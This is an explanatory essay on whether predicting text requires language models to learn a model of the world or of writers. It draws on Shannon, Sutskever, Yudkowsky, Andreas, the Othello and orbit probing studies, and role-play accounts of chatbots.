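# Text as a projection of the world: what a model must learn to predict human writing

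## The claim and the terms it rests on

A large language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers) that learns from written text to predict what comes next in a passage. ChatGPT and its competitors all start out this way. Because the training task contains only text, researchers disagree about what the trained network has learned. Some think it has learned habits of language and little else, while others think it must also have learned something about the people, places and events that the language describes. In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, summarized the second view by saying that text is a projection of the world, so a network that predicts text well learns about the world.

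### Predicting the next token

Language models cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (some older models work with single characters). Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. During training, the model predicts each next token in text that people have already written. After each batch of many tokens, a procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens that came next would have received slightly more probability. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer to each prediction is the token that comes next.

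The measure of success is the loss, and it is easiest to follow in bits. The loss on one token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the network gave to it. Suppose a passage reads "She poured the tea into the", and the network gives "cup" a probability of 1/2, "pot" 1/8 and "sink" 1/32. If the next word turns out to be "cup", the loss is 1 bit. "Pot" costs 3 bits, since 1/8 is 1/2 multiplied by itself three times, and "sink" costs 5. A network that was certain and right would pay nothing, and one that gave the true word a probability of zero would pay an infinite price, so a good predictor never rules anything out completely. For a text of *n* tokens the loss is the average:

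loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ log₂ *p*(token | all the tokens before it)

Lower is better. Two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 cost 4 bits together, or 2 bits per token.

Bits also measure the size of files, and the two uses of the unit match closely. Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) shows why with a guessing game. Shannon asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and wrote a dash for each correct guess and the true letter after each miss. The guesser got 89 of 129 letters right, or 69%, so most of the record consisted of dashes. Shannon pointed out that the whole passage could still be recovered from this record with the help of an identical twin of the guesser, who would guess right and wrong at the same places and use the written letters to correct each miss.

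A modern compressor replaces the twins with two copies of a language model. Arithmetic coding uses almost exactly −log₂ *p* bits to encode a token of probability *p*, so the compressed file is about as long as the total loss. A better predictor therefore makes a shorter file, but the sender and receiver both need the model, which may be much larger than anything they send.

### What Sutskever said in March 2023

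Sutskever made his claim on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA. In Alan D. Thompson's edited transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he granted that a next-word predictor may look as if it learned only statistical correlations. But he said that to learn those correlations well enough to compress the text, the network has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text". He described the text as a projection of the world, from which the network learns about people, their hopes and motives, their interactions and the situations they get into. He added that more accurate prediction gives a higher-resolution picture, and illustrated this with the page of a detective novel on which the next word is the culprit's name.

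In geometry, a shadow on a wall is a projection of a solid object. Its shape depends on the object in a regular way, but it loses a dimension, and differently shaped objects can cast the same shadow. The metaphor implies that text carries information about the world but leaves some out. In the transcript, the projection is clearly the text, but NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), the company's own account of the conversation, is worded more loosely, and there the projection could be either the text or the network's representation of it.

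The phrase about the process that produced the text is ambiguous in a way that matters more. For nearly everything on the internet before 2023, that process was a person writing. A model of the process might be a model of the writer, of what the writer wrote about, or some mixture. Sutskever wanted both. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel later that month, he said that predicting a token well means understanding the reality that led to it. He explained this mostly in terms of people, saying that they have thoughts, feelings and ideas that a good enough predictor could deduce. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, he described pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text".

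The claim concerns pretraining, the stage of building a chatbot that produces a base model. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training to behave as an assistant. It continues documents, so it may answer a question or follow it with four more, as though the passage came from an exam paper. A second stage turns the base model into an assistant. The standard method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses human judgements to train a reward function (a program that scores outputs) and then uses the scores to train the model. Sutskever told Huang that this second stage adds no new knowledge and only communicates what the developers want the network to be.

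That description is now dated. In the November 2025 interview, Sutskever said, citing posts on Twitter, that developers now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. He described a version of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts a problem thousands of steps long and then receives a grade. If an assistant trained this way solves a puzzle, its success could come from pretraining or reinforcement learning, so base models give cleaner evidence about what prediction alone teaches.

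### Forerunners

In *Distributional Structure* (1954), the linguist Zellig Harris defined the distribution of a linguistic element as the sum of its environments, meaning all the arrangements of other elements in which it occurs. He held that one can describe a language completely in these terms, without referring to meaning or history. Later researchers drew on this work, and on the British linguist J. R. Firth's remark that you know a word by the company it keeps, to form the distributional hypothesis that similar words appear in similar contexts. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, caution that Harris and Firth, whom textbooks cite together, had divergent theories of meaning.

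Harris thought the structures of form and meaning were similar in various respects but not identical, and he denied that the structure of a language conforms to the structure of physical nature. He did see a closer correlation in connected discourse, above all in reports of experiments and in mathematical proofs. Magnus Sahlgren, in *The Distributional Hypothesis*, goes further and argues that distributional representations are full accounts of linguistic meaning if one accepts the assumptions of the distributional approach. Much of the later disagreement is about whether to accept those assumptions.

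In 1951 Shannon estimated how predictable English is. The entropy of a language is the average number of bits per letter that the best possible predictor would need, so it is a lower bound on the loss. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would take 4.76 bits. Knowing how common each letter is lowers this to 4.03, knowing the previous letter as well to 3.32, and knowing the previous two to 3.1. Shannon had no frequency tables for longer contexts, so he used a human guesser. With fourteen letters of context, his method put the entropy between 1.2 and 2.1 bits, and with a hundred letters between 0.6 and 1.3. His samples were small and came from a single biography of Thomas Jefferson, and he warned of considerable sampling error. Matt Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, later put the figure at 1.1 bits or less.

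Shannon attributed the guesser's advantage over the frequency tables to an enormous implicit knowledge of the statistics of the language, including its words, idioms, clichés and grammar. In the guessing game's passage about a room with a reading lamp on a desk, the guesser needed only "rea" to complete "reading lamp" and only "d" to complete "desk". That might show a memory for stock phrases or some knowledge of how rooms are furnished. The score is the same either way, so the experiment can't distinguish the two. Mahoney drew the ambitious conclusion that predicting text as well as a human does is equivalent to solving artificial intelligence.

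Sutskever told Huang that the first big idea at OpenAI was learning through compression, and that it led to several projects there, including one whose result, in his view, validated the idea. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. It reached 1.12 bits per byte, where uncompressed text takes 8. (Shannon's figures are for a 27-symbol alphabet and a different kind of prose, so they are not directly comparable.) They then fitted a simple classifier to the network's 4,096 internal units to separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and noticed that it relied on very few of them. A threshold on just one unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

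The researchers also held the unit at its extremes while the network generated text. The network wrote happy reviews at the positive extreme and complaints, with an occasional compliment, at the negative one. OpenAI announced the result in *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017). Its researchers were very surprised, and they conjectured that the effect is a general property of certain large networks that learn to predict the next step in their input.

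A reviewer's satisfaction is an example of a hidden variable, a fact that shapes a text without having to be stated in it. Some reviews state it, but it also affects the choice of words in sentences that never mention it, so a network that keeps track of it has slightly lower loss on each of those sentences. The 2017 network did much worse on text other than reviews. On a test of whether two sentences mean similar things, which used descriptions of pictures such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", it did worse than earlier systems. Radford and colleagues blamed the training text, which consisted only of product reviews. Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, re-examined the neuron and urged caution in inferring meanings from single units.

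Sutskever credits this work, and Alec Radford in particular, with leading to GPT-1, the first model in the series that includes GPT-4. He was already discussing the connection between prediction and comprehension in October 2022, as a guest on the *Clearer Thinking* podcast.

### What counts as a world model

Sutskever told Huang that pretraining amounts to "learning a world model". The term "world model" has several meanings in AI research, some of which involve a simulator that predicts the results of actions. In the more modest sense that fits the dispute about text, a world model is an internal representation of the world outside the text, which the network uses to make its predictions.

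Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this into something one can test. Their set-up has a world *W*, and an observation function α that turns the state of the world into the data *X* which the network receives. For a language model α is the whole business of people writing things down, so it plays the part of Sutskever's projection. The network computes some internal activations *Z* from the data by a function *f*₁ and goes on to its output *Y*. Now take a simplified description *M* of the world, such as "the reviewer is pleased". The activations contain a world model if a simple function *g*, applied to them, gives the same answer as a simple description φ of the world itself:

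φ(*W*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*W*)))

*g* is usually a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a given property from a network's internal activations. It has to be simple because a complex enough *g* could do the computation itself, and its success would then be weak evidence that the network represents the property. For the sentiment neuron, *g* reads the value of one unit, and φ is a human labeller's judgment of the review's sentiment. φ is the weak point of this example, because the labeller sees only the review and can record only an impression of the writer's mood.

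Li and colleagues add conditions that screen out trivial cases. They call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function can read *M* straight from the input. Counts of how often words occur near each other already encode, roughly, which capital belongs to which country, so finding a map of the world inside a network does not prove that the map is learned in this sense. A world model is *emergent* if one cannot read *M* off the output either, as one could if the task were to label sentiment. It is *causal* if changing *M* inside the network changes the output to match.

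The intervention clearly shows that the sentiment neuron passes the causal test. Whether it counts as learned depends on which alternatives we treat as equally simple. No single byte of a review reveals its sentiment, so the neuron predicts sentiment far better than any one byte. But a standard classifier that used short word sequences and was trained on labelled reviews reached 91.87% on the same IMDB test, less than half a point below the neuron.

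Under this definition, good performance alone does not show that a system has a world model. Li and colleagues observe that a program could perfectly predict the next state of the board in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and that it would be unhelpful to say this program has a model of the game. They also expect messy results from large systems, where a world model may operate only on some kinds of input and alongside rules of thumb.

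### Three questions and three positions

Sutskever's statement combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is what an ideal predictor, one with the lowest loss any predictor could reach, would need to represent. This is a question for mathematics and philosophy, and no experiment on an existing network settles it. The second is how much text contains about the world, whether or not any program can yet extract it, and this is investigated by studying the writing itself. The third is what trained networks learn, given limited data, limited size and a training procedure that can reinforce any shortcut that lowers the loss.

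To predict the rest of a review complaining that a power cord died within a week, an ideal predictor would need to know the buyer's mood, and probably something about what a person cannot do without a power cord. The review is good evidence of the mood but weaker evidence about the cord, since the wall socket may have been at fault. A thousand reviews of the same cord would be better evidence about it. Radford and colleagues found a unit in the 2017 network that tracks the mood. They were studying sentiment and did not report whether any part of the network tracked the cord.

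There are three competing positions on these questions. Sutskever's world-model position is that predicting text well enough requires, and so produces, a model of the world the text describes. The writer-model position is that prediction produces a model of writers, their beliefs and the conventions of documents. The grounding objection is that text without perception, action or reference cannot teach what words are about.

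The sentiment neuron fits the first two positions about equally well. Li and colleagues call it a model of the world and, in the same sentence, a model of the writer's state of mind, which is consistent because writers are part of the world. The two positions differ when a writer is mistaken, lying or making things up, because the words then reflect the writer's state of mind and not the facts. A lower loss would not answer the grounding objection, which concerns the kind of data and would apply even to a perfect predictor. Sutskever replied to Huang on that point that learning from text instead of images is a matter of an exchange rate. He argued that visual information, such as colour, does get into text, but slowly, and that there is a great deal of text.

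## The case that predicting text requires a model of the world

The world-model position starts from how a sentence comes to exist. Something happens, a person sees it or hears about it, and that person writes something down. Let *w* stand for a state of the world and *a* for an author, including what the author has seen, believes and wants. The probability of a text is then

P(text) = Σ P(*w*) × P(*a* | *w*) × P(text | *a*, *w*)

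where the sum runs over every combination of world and author. P(*w*) is how likely the world is to be in that state, P(*a* | *w*) is how likely such a world is to supply such an author, and P(text | *a*, *w*) is how likely that author is to write exactly this. The text doesn't have to mention *w* or *a*, so both are hidden variables.

Theorists often work with a simpler version. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats each document as the result of drawing a latent context and then words that suit it. In its example, friends are ordering in a bar. A predictor that uses only the last few words no longer has this context and might continue the order with "three course menu". A predictor that keeps the context gives more probability to "beer" and "wine".

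For a predictor, the useful form of the equation concerns the next word:

P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(*w*, *a* | text so far) × P(next word | *w*, *a*, text so far)

P(*w*, *a* | text so far) is the probability of each combination of world and author, given the text so far. The other factor is the probability of what comes next, given that combination. An ideal predictor's probabilities must equal this sum, but the equation does not imply that it computes them this way.

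### What ignoring a hidden variable costs

Imagine a large collection of phone transcripts in which callers ask a shop whether it has fresh bread. Half the time the bakery delivered that morning (state A), and half the time it didn't (state B). Something earlier in the call always reveals which. In state A, the shopkeeper's next word is "yes" with probability 0.9, since the bread sometimes sells out. In state B, the probability is 0.1, since bread occasionally arrives from somewhere else. Otherwise the next word is "no".

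A predictor that ignores the delivery sees "yes" half the time overall. The best it can do is to give "yes" and "no" a probability of 1/2 each, which costs 1 bit per call. A predictor that works out the state gives 0.9 to the likelier word. Nine times in ten it is right and pays −log₂ 0.9, or 0.152 bits. One time in ten it is wrong and pays −log₂ 0.1, or 3.322 bits. The average is

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits

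Knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the next word by 0.53 bits. Information theorists call this reduction the mutual information between the state and the next word. The remaining 0.47 bits come from the shopkeeper's own unpredictability, which no predictor can remove with the same evidence.

Weaker evidence reduces the loss by less. If the earlier part of the call makes one state only 80% likely, the best probability to assign to the more likely answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the loss is 0.83 bits. If the call contains no clue, the loss returns to 1 bit, and modeling deliveries does not improve the prediction.

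The same reasoning applies to any hidden variable that leaves a trace in the text so far and affects the words that follow. A predictor that ignores such a variable has a higher loss than necessary. This follows mathematically, and none of the critics discussed below dispute it. The argument applies widely because people write about nearly everything they notice. A fact such as the date of a war or the boiling point of water affects the wording of thousands of documents by people who never met.

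That repetition connects prediction with compression, because a network that stored the common cause once could use it in all of those documents. In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L.A. Paul note that a language model's weights are too small to memorise its training text. A small set of variables that captures how some part of the world works can serve both compression and prediction. They speculate that compression could therefore recover the processes that generated the data, including the situations that people perceived and then wrote about.

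Some writers support the argument with an analogy to the brain. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself when the prediction fails. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes this as a very close though inexact analogue of next-token prediction, and points out that in the brain the process produces a world model. The analogy shows that a system can learn well by predicting. It is weaker evidence that predicting text requires a model of the world, because light reaches the eye directly from the object, while a description reaches the reader through someone who chose to write it.

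### Whether a predictor can surpass the people it predicts

In the March 2023 interview, Patel asked Sutskever whether next-token prediction could only match human performance and never surpass it, since the training text comes from people. Sutskever disagreed that it was limited in this way. He said one could ask a smart enough network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, he said, the network may well be able to extrapolate how they would behave.

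Patel asked where the network would get that insight. Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of regular people. He said that once a network had deduced how people think from what they write, it could combine characteristics that no actual person combines and guess what a person with that combination would do. He said this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

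In terms of the formula, Sutskever proposed asking for text by an author *a* who never occurs. But training scores only predictions about text that somebody wrote, so it can't correct a wrong guess about what this imaginary genius would write. The quality of the guess depends entirely on how well the network generalises from the authors it has seen, which the arithmetic of the bread example doesn't cover.

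### Texts that are harder to predict than to write

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, reached a similar conclusion without using an imaginary author. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he quoted with approval Sutskever's idea that text is a shadow of the causal processes that produced it. He mainly argues that a predictor may have to be more intelligent than the writer, because it often has to work out things the writer didn't have to.

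One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, then the first prime, then the second. Whoever made the list picked the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. But a predictor reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it, which is extremely hard for large numbers. If each prime has a hundred digits, there are roughly 4 × 10⁹⁷ possible primes, so a predictor that can't factor the product has a loss of more than 300 bits on the first one. The second adds very little loss, since finding it takes only a division. If the product came last, the predictor could find it by multiplying, and almost all of the difficulty would be gone. Another of his examples uses a hash function, which scrambles a text into a short code that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A list that gives the code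 before the text is hard to predict for the same reason.

These two examples show that the skill needed to predict text isn't capped at human ability, but they require factoring and code-breaking rather than knowledge of people or places. The results section of a scientific paper best supports the world-model position, because its content depends on how an experiment turned out. A predictor that has read only the methods section and gives the actual results a high probability needs a better theory of the subject than the scientists had when they started. Yudkowsky makes the same point about news stories, which report the day's events that perhaps nobody alive could have foreseen.

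He also argued that a language model learns to predict human errors, and that something able to predict exactly which errors a person will make need not be prone to them, just as an actress who plays a clumsy character need not be clumsy. He added that people may spend days writing a text that the network has to predict in a fixed number of computing steps per word. He concluded that predicting text is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if networks learned to do it by thinking the way people do.

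*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, makes the same argument against the view that the smartest human authors set a limit on what a model can learn. Its author admits to having long been confused about this.

### What the critics conceded and what they didn't

Yudkowsky published the post on a discussion forum, where the comments run longer than the post. Most of the critics accepted that improving at text prediction doesn't become easier, or stop being rewarded, once a system reaches human level, and objected to other things.

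One reviewer accused Yudkowsky of a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim while advertising a bold one. The reviewer said the post argues only that the training task is a prediction task, while its title and last sentence claim that the trained systems are predictors. Another objection was that people also predict what their senses will report next and could improve at this without limit, so it isn't clear in what sense predicting text is harder than being human. Defenders answered that the post compares the prediction task with the level humans actually reach. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant something like this, though his wording reads more naturally as the stronger claim about the tasks themselves.

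The most important objection here is that we can infer little from a task's difficulty about what a system learns by training on it. A commenter illustrated this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than some famous problems in mathematics. A program trained on it would presumably keep winning a third of its games, and its play would reveal nothing about code-breaking. Its loss would stay at log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits per move, until it broke the encryption, because partial progress would not improve its predictions.

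Many hidden variables in ordinary text differ in this respect. The partial clue in the bread example already saved 0.17 bits, so a training procedure can improve the model through many small adjustments. Results sections probably lie in between. A network can easily learn that published experiments tend to succeed, and that effects in psychology are usually modest, long before it can predict a particular finding. Those early gains come as much from knowing the conventions of papers as from knowing the subject.

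Another commenter distinguished two ways a model could predict how a news story turns out, and the loss alone doesn't show which one it uses. The model could predict the outcome directly, or it could predict the written reasoning of a person thinking about the outcome. If the model does better by the second method, part of its ability comes from copying useful steps that people take. This is close to the view of language models as simulators of writers, which is part of the writer-model position.

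### Useful for prediction, or a model of the world

The arithmetic shows that a good predictor must keep whatever in the context helps prediction. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) formalizes this by calling a summary of the context *predictive sufficient* if the correct probabilities of the next token can be computed from the summary alone. The rest of the context then makes no difference to the loss on that token. For example, if each token depends only on the one before it, the previous token is a sufficient summary, and a predictor can discard everything earlier. The definition covers only the next token, not the rest of the text.

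This definition doesn't require the summary to describe the world. In the bread example, one predictor could represent the delivery, the shop and the habits of shopkeepers, and work out from them that the answer is probably "yes". Another could use a rule that "yes" becomes more likely after the words "the van came". If the rule covers all the clues in the transcripts, both predictors have a loss of 0.47 bits. The reduction of 0.53 bits comes from telling the two kinds of call apart, and it is the same whether a network does so with a model of bakeries or with a list of phrases.

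Yildirim and Paul describe this gap as a leap of faith. They observe that there are many ways to compress a dataset, and that these yield different approximations of its regularities. They distinguish *instrumental knowledge*, the ability to do tasks such as answering questions and translating, from *worldly knowledge*, which draws on a structured model of things in the world. They accept that language models have instrumental knowledge. This might exist without much worldly knowledge. A machine translation system, for example, could learn how phrases correspond across languages with little knowledge of the physical world they describe.

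Yildirim and Paul also asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten attempts. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer in eight out of ten. The physical situation was the same, so a model of objects and forces should have handled both. They suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the phrases were based on patterns in its training text, which would work worse for rarer phrases. This is only one pair of questions to a system from 2023, and GPT-4 may also have had a partial model of balancing that the unusual wording failed to engage.

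Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, dispute even the proposal that language models have instrumental knowledge. They argue that it treats language models as agents when they are only models, and they also reject what it suggests about causal understanding.

Yildirim and Paul's best evidence that a network can learn a world model through prediction comes from the board game Othello. In work that predates the definition of a world model described above, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves from the sequence of moves so far. Probes could read the state of the whole board from the network's activations, and changing the board state represented there changed its predictions to match. Yildirim and Paul thought this made it realistic that prediction could produce a world model, but they had three reservations. The network was trained on over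 a million games from a tiny domain, and nobody knows whether the internet covers the real world nearly as densely. Each square had its own token, whereas sentences don't come divided into the basic parts of the world. And a full model of something like moving objects may take so much computation that a network will learn only a coarse one wherever that is good enough for the text it commonly processes.

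Later work supports the reservation about coarseness. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them further to output the board. The boards were often wrong, but they frequently had the same legal moves as the true ones. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board to determine the legal next moves, roughly as one would expect from the definition of a sufficient summary.

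In a larger experiment, the same researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, with the planets' positions written as sequences of tokens. It predicted the positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, on a scale where 1 is an exact match. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. If it had been using Newton's laws, this should have been easy, but the forces it produced were inaccurate. When the researchers searched for a formula that fit these forces, they found a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

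In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were close together. It never formed an accurate map of space, and without distances it could hardly compute forces. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't accumulate. These networks predicted well, but what they represented depended on how much of the past they were given.

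| | Network that sees 2 past positions | Network that sees 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| How well a probe reads the force (R²) | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| How well a probe reads the shape of the orbit (R²) | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error in predicting later positions | higher | lower |

When given only two positions, the network had to compute something like Newton's forces. When given a hundred, it fitted an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton, and continued the curve. Fitting an ellipse was less sensitive to noise and predicted more accurately, so a researcher who selected networks by their predictions would choose the one that didn't compute the precise forces. Liu and colleagues conclude that good prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient.

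That conclusion depends on what counts as a world model. The size and shape of an orbit are facts about the solar system, so a network that encodes them does model part of the world under the definition in the previous section. It lacks a precise model of the forces that cause the orbit. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that predictors learn only surface patterns, and much better evidence that prediction alone doesn't determine which features of reality the network will represent. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represented the forces would predict better in unfamiliar cases, where a curve fitted to familiar orbits would fail, but they didn't test this.

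### How far the learning carries

Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that a network could extrapolate to people who don't exist, which also depends on handling unfamiliar cases. By November 2025 he was much less satisfied with how models handle them. In their second interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this fundamental. He described asking a model to fix a bug and having it introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

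Sutskever compared the models with a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another practises for a hundred hours, does nearly as well, and is likely to have the better career. Patel wondered whether pretraining might resemble the 10,000 hours, with so much data that a model needs little generalisation. Sutskever didn't accept or reject this outright. He said the main strengths of pretraining are that there is so much data and that nobody has to choose it, but that it is very hard to tell how a model relies on that data. He added that a model might make a mistake because the data happened to support that case less well.

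He also gave other explanations for the failures he described. Reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, and developers may design it around the tests on which they want good scores, so the failures can't all be taken as evidence that prediction teaches too little. He did not withdraw the idea that text is a projection of the world. But a network that had recovered the reality behind its training text ought to be able to use that knowledge in situations the text barely covers, and he thought people were far better at this. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, he said, but "whatever they do know, they know much more deeply somehow".

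## The case that the model learned is of writers and documents

In 2025, Sutskever doubted how well models generalize from what they have learned. People who hold the writer-model position have a more basic doubt about what models learn in the first place. They think a network that predicts text well has learned about the people who write and the kinds of documents they produce, and about the rest of the world only as much as it needs to model those people and documents.

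Suppose that, the morning after a lunar eclipse, three people each begin a sentence with "Last night's eclipse shows that". A student sitting a physics exam continues with "the Earth passed between the Sun and the Moon", an astrologer writing a horoscope with "an old friendship has run its course", and a man on a flat-earth forum with "NASA will say anything". To predict the last two endings, it helps much more to know who is writing, what they believe and want, and what kind of document it is than to know more about the Moon.

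The formula in the previous section makes the point exact. Its author, *a*, already comes with everything that person has seen, believes and wants, so once we fix the author, the state of the world, *w*, has nothing left to add:

P(next word | *w*, *a*, text so far) = P(next word | *a*, text so far)

Except in text that machines write, such as a weather station's log, an eclipse gets into a sentence only through somebody who saw it, read about it or made it up. The nearest cause of the next word is therefore a writer. A predictor may still need to learn about the sky, because it isn't told what *a* is, and a good physics student's beliefs include a lot of physics.

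### Inferring the writer

Jacob Andreas (2022) carefully states this position in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He uses a standard description of people who act for reasons, in which a person has beliefs about the state of the world and desires about how it should be. The person forms an intention to communicate something based on these beliefs and desires, and the intention produces an utterance, which is the only part of this process in a language model's training data.

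Andreas claims that language models, while predicting the next word, sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, or of people mentioned in it. He also claims that these representations affect what the models write, much as a person's intentions affect what they say. He doesn't claim that the models are humanlike in any general sense.

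He asks what should follow the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are". Grammar and ordinary knowledge are enough to predict the next word. But if that word turns out to be "sentient", predicting the evidence requires some idea of what else a person who believes this would believe. The same is true of the flat-earth post, where the sentence after "NASA will say anything" is more likely to be about the Moon landings than about geometry.

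Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes, and nothing in it states the author's type. He trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and had it generate more. Of the new articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author, which is close to the real mixture. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

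A probe that read the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy, which is probably about as good as possible. If the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, and each proposition is one token, then one in sixteen O-type articles opens with five propositions from a single set. Those openings look the same as an A's or a B's, so the best achievable accuracy would be just under 98%.

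So a predictor can infer the author when there is nothing else to infer. But nothing in this encyclopedia corresponds to the eclipse, because none of its propositions is true or false of anything. The experiment therefore can't show what a network learns when most of its authors are describing the same real things, such as the Moon.

For evidence from ordinary text, Andreas uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, a model answered roughly 38% of them truthfully. When the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, the figure rose to 58%. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, it was under 20%. None of the prompts contained facts about the test questions, so the same network could answer many of them either truthfully or falsely, depending on the supposed writer.

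Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a model trained on people who disagree to hold a belief, as a whole, about any proposition. The beliefs belong to the people it models in a given context. That seems right as a description of the network's outputs, but it doesn't settle whether the network also records which answers are true or only which answers professors give. The two records would match on every question the professors get right.

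### What it takes to predict a competent writer

Defenders of the world-model position can accept most of this and reply that a model of the exam student has to include a model of the sky. Suppose the exam asks when a total eclipse ended if it began at 21:10 and lasted 74 minutes. A competent student writes 22:24, and no amount of information about the student's character is enough to predict that answer. Similarly, anyone who wants to predict a thermometer's reading has to predict the weather, even though the liquid in the tube is the nearest cause of the reading.

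How well the reply works depends on the writer. Training on the exam answer pushes a network to learn astronomy, and the flat-earth post pushes it to learn a false astronomy. The horoscope pushes it to learn the conventions of horoscopes, which address the reader as "you", keep to love, money and work, and avoid claims specific enough to be proved wrong. The astrologer may not believe the horoscope, in which case those conventions explain the sentence better than any belief does. Andreas acknowledges that his scheme is a simplification here, since people also write from emotion, or with no particular intention to communicate.

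The reply also does not show that the network models the student's thinking. The gap that Yildirim and Paul describe, discussed in the previous section, applies to people as much as to planets, and a network could predict most exam answers from the stock phrases of textbooks. However, Yudkowsky's examples suggest that a predictor sometimes needs to know more than the writer did.

### Simulators and role play

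In 2022 a writer using the pseudonym Janus proposed a broader description, which most later versions borrow. Janus called the network a simulator and the characters in its output simulacra, and compared the network to the laws of physics, which govern everything that happens but have no goals. On this view, it makes sense to ask whether the forum poster whose text the model is generating believes that the Earth is flat, but not whether the model itself believes it.

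Janus's version is less tied to writers than the others discussed here. A simulator can generate an argument between several people or a rock rolling down a hill, and Janus pointed out that some predictions, such as the year in a timestamp, concern how things are and not what anybody is trying to achieve. On this reading, the idea is nearly neutral between the world-model and writer-model positions, since the rules the network has learned could be about the sky or about how people discuss it.

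Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the idea to chatbots. A developer can turn a base model into a simple chatbot by placing a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue before the user's words. The most likely continuation is then what such an assistant would say, so the model plays that character. Shanahan and colleagues stress that the model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than settling on one fully specified character in advance. The range narrows as the conversation goes on.

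They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object will answer each question in a way that fits its earlier answers, without having picked an object. When the player gives up, the chatbot names one. If the player regenerates that last response, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. A person who had thought of a teapot would say "teapot" both times. They add that a program could easily avoid this by recording an object where the player can't see it.

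Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no stance on whether the network represents these characters internally. They offer role play as a way to talk about a chatbot's behaviour without treating it as a person. Andreas's claims are easier to refute because they are about what is inside the network, which researchers can probe.

Shanahan and colleagues also use role play to explain errors. Suppose a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup says that France, the 2018 winners, are the champions. They say we should expect this from a simulation of a knowledgeable person speaking from the standpoint of 2018. We should also expect it from a network with an out-of-date model of the world, so the example doesn't favour either position. The horoscope is a better example for their view, because out-of-date astronomy wouldn't lead anyone to predict the end of a friendship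 from an eclipse.

### Assistants as selected characters

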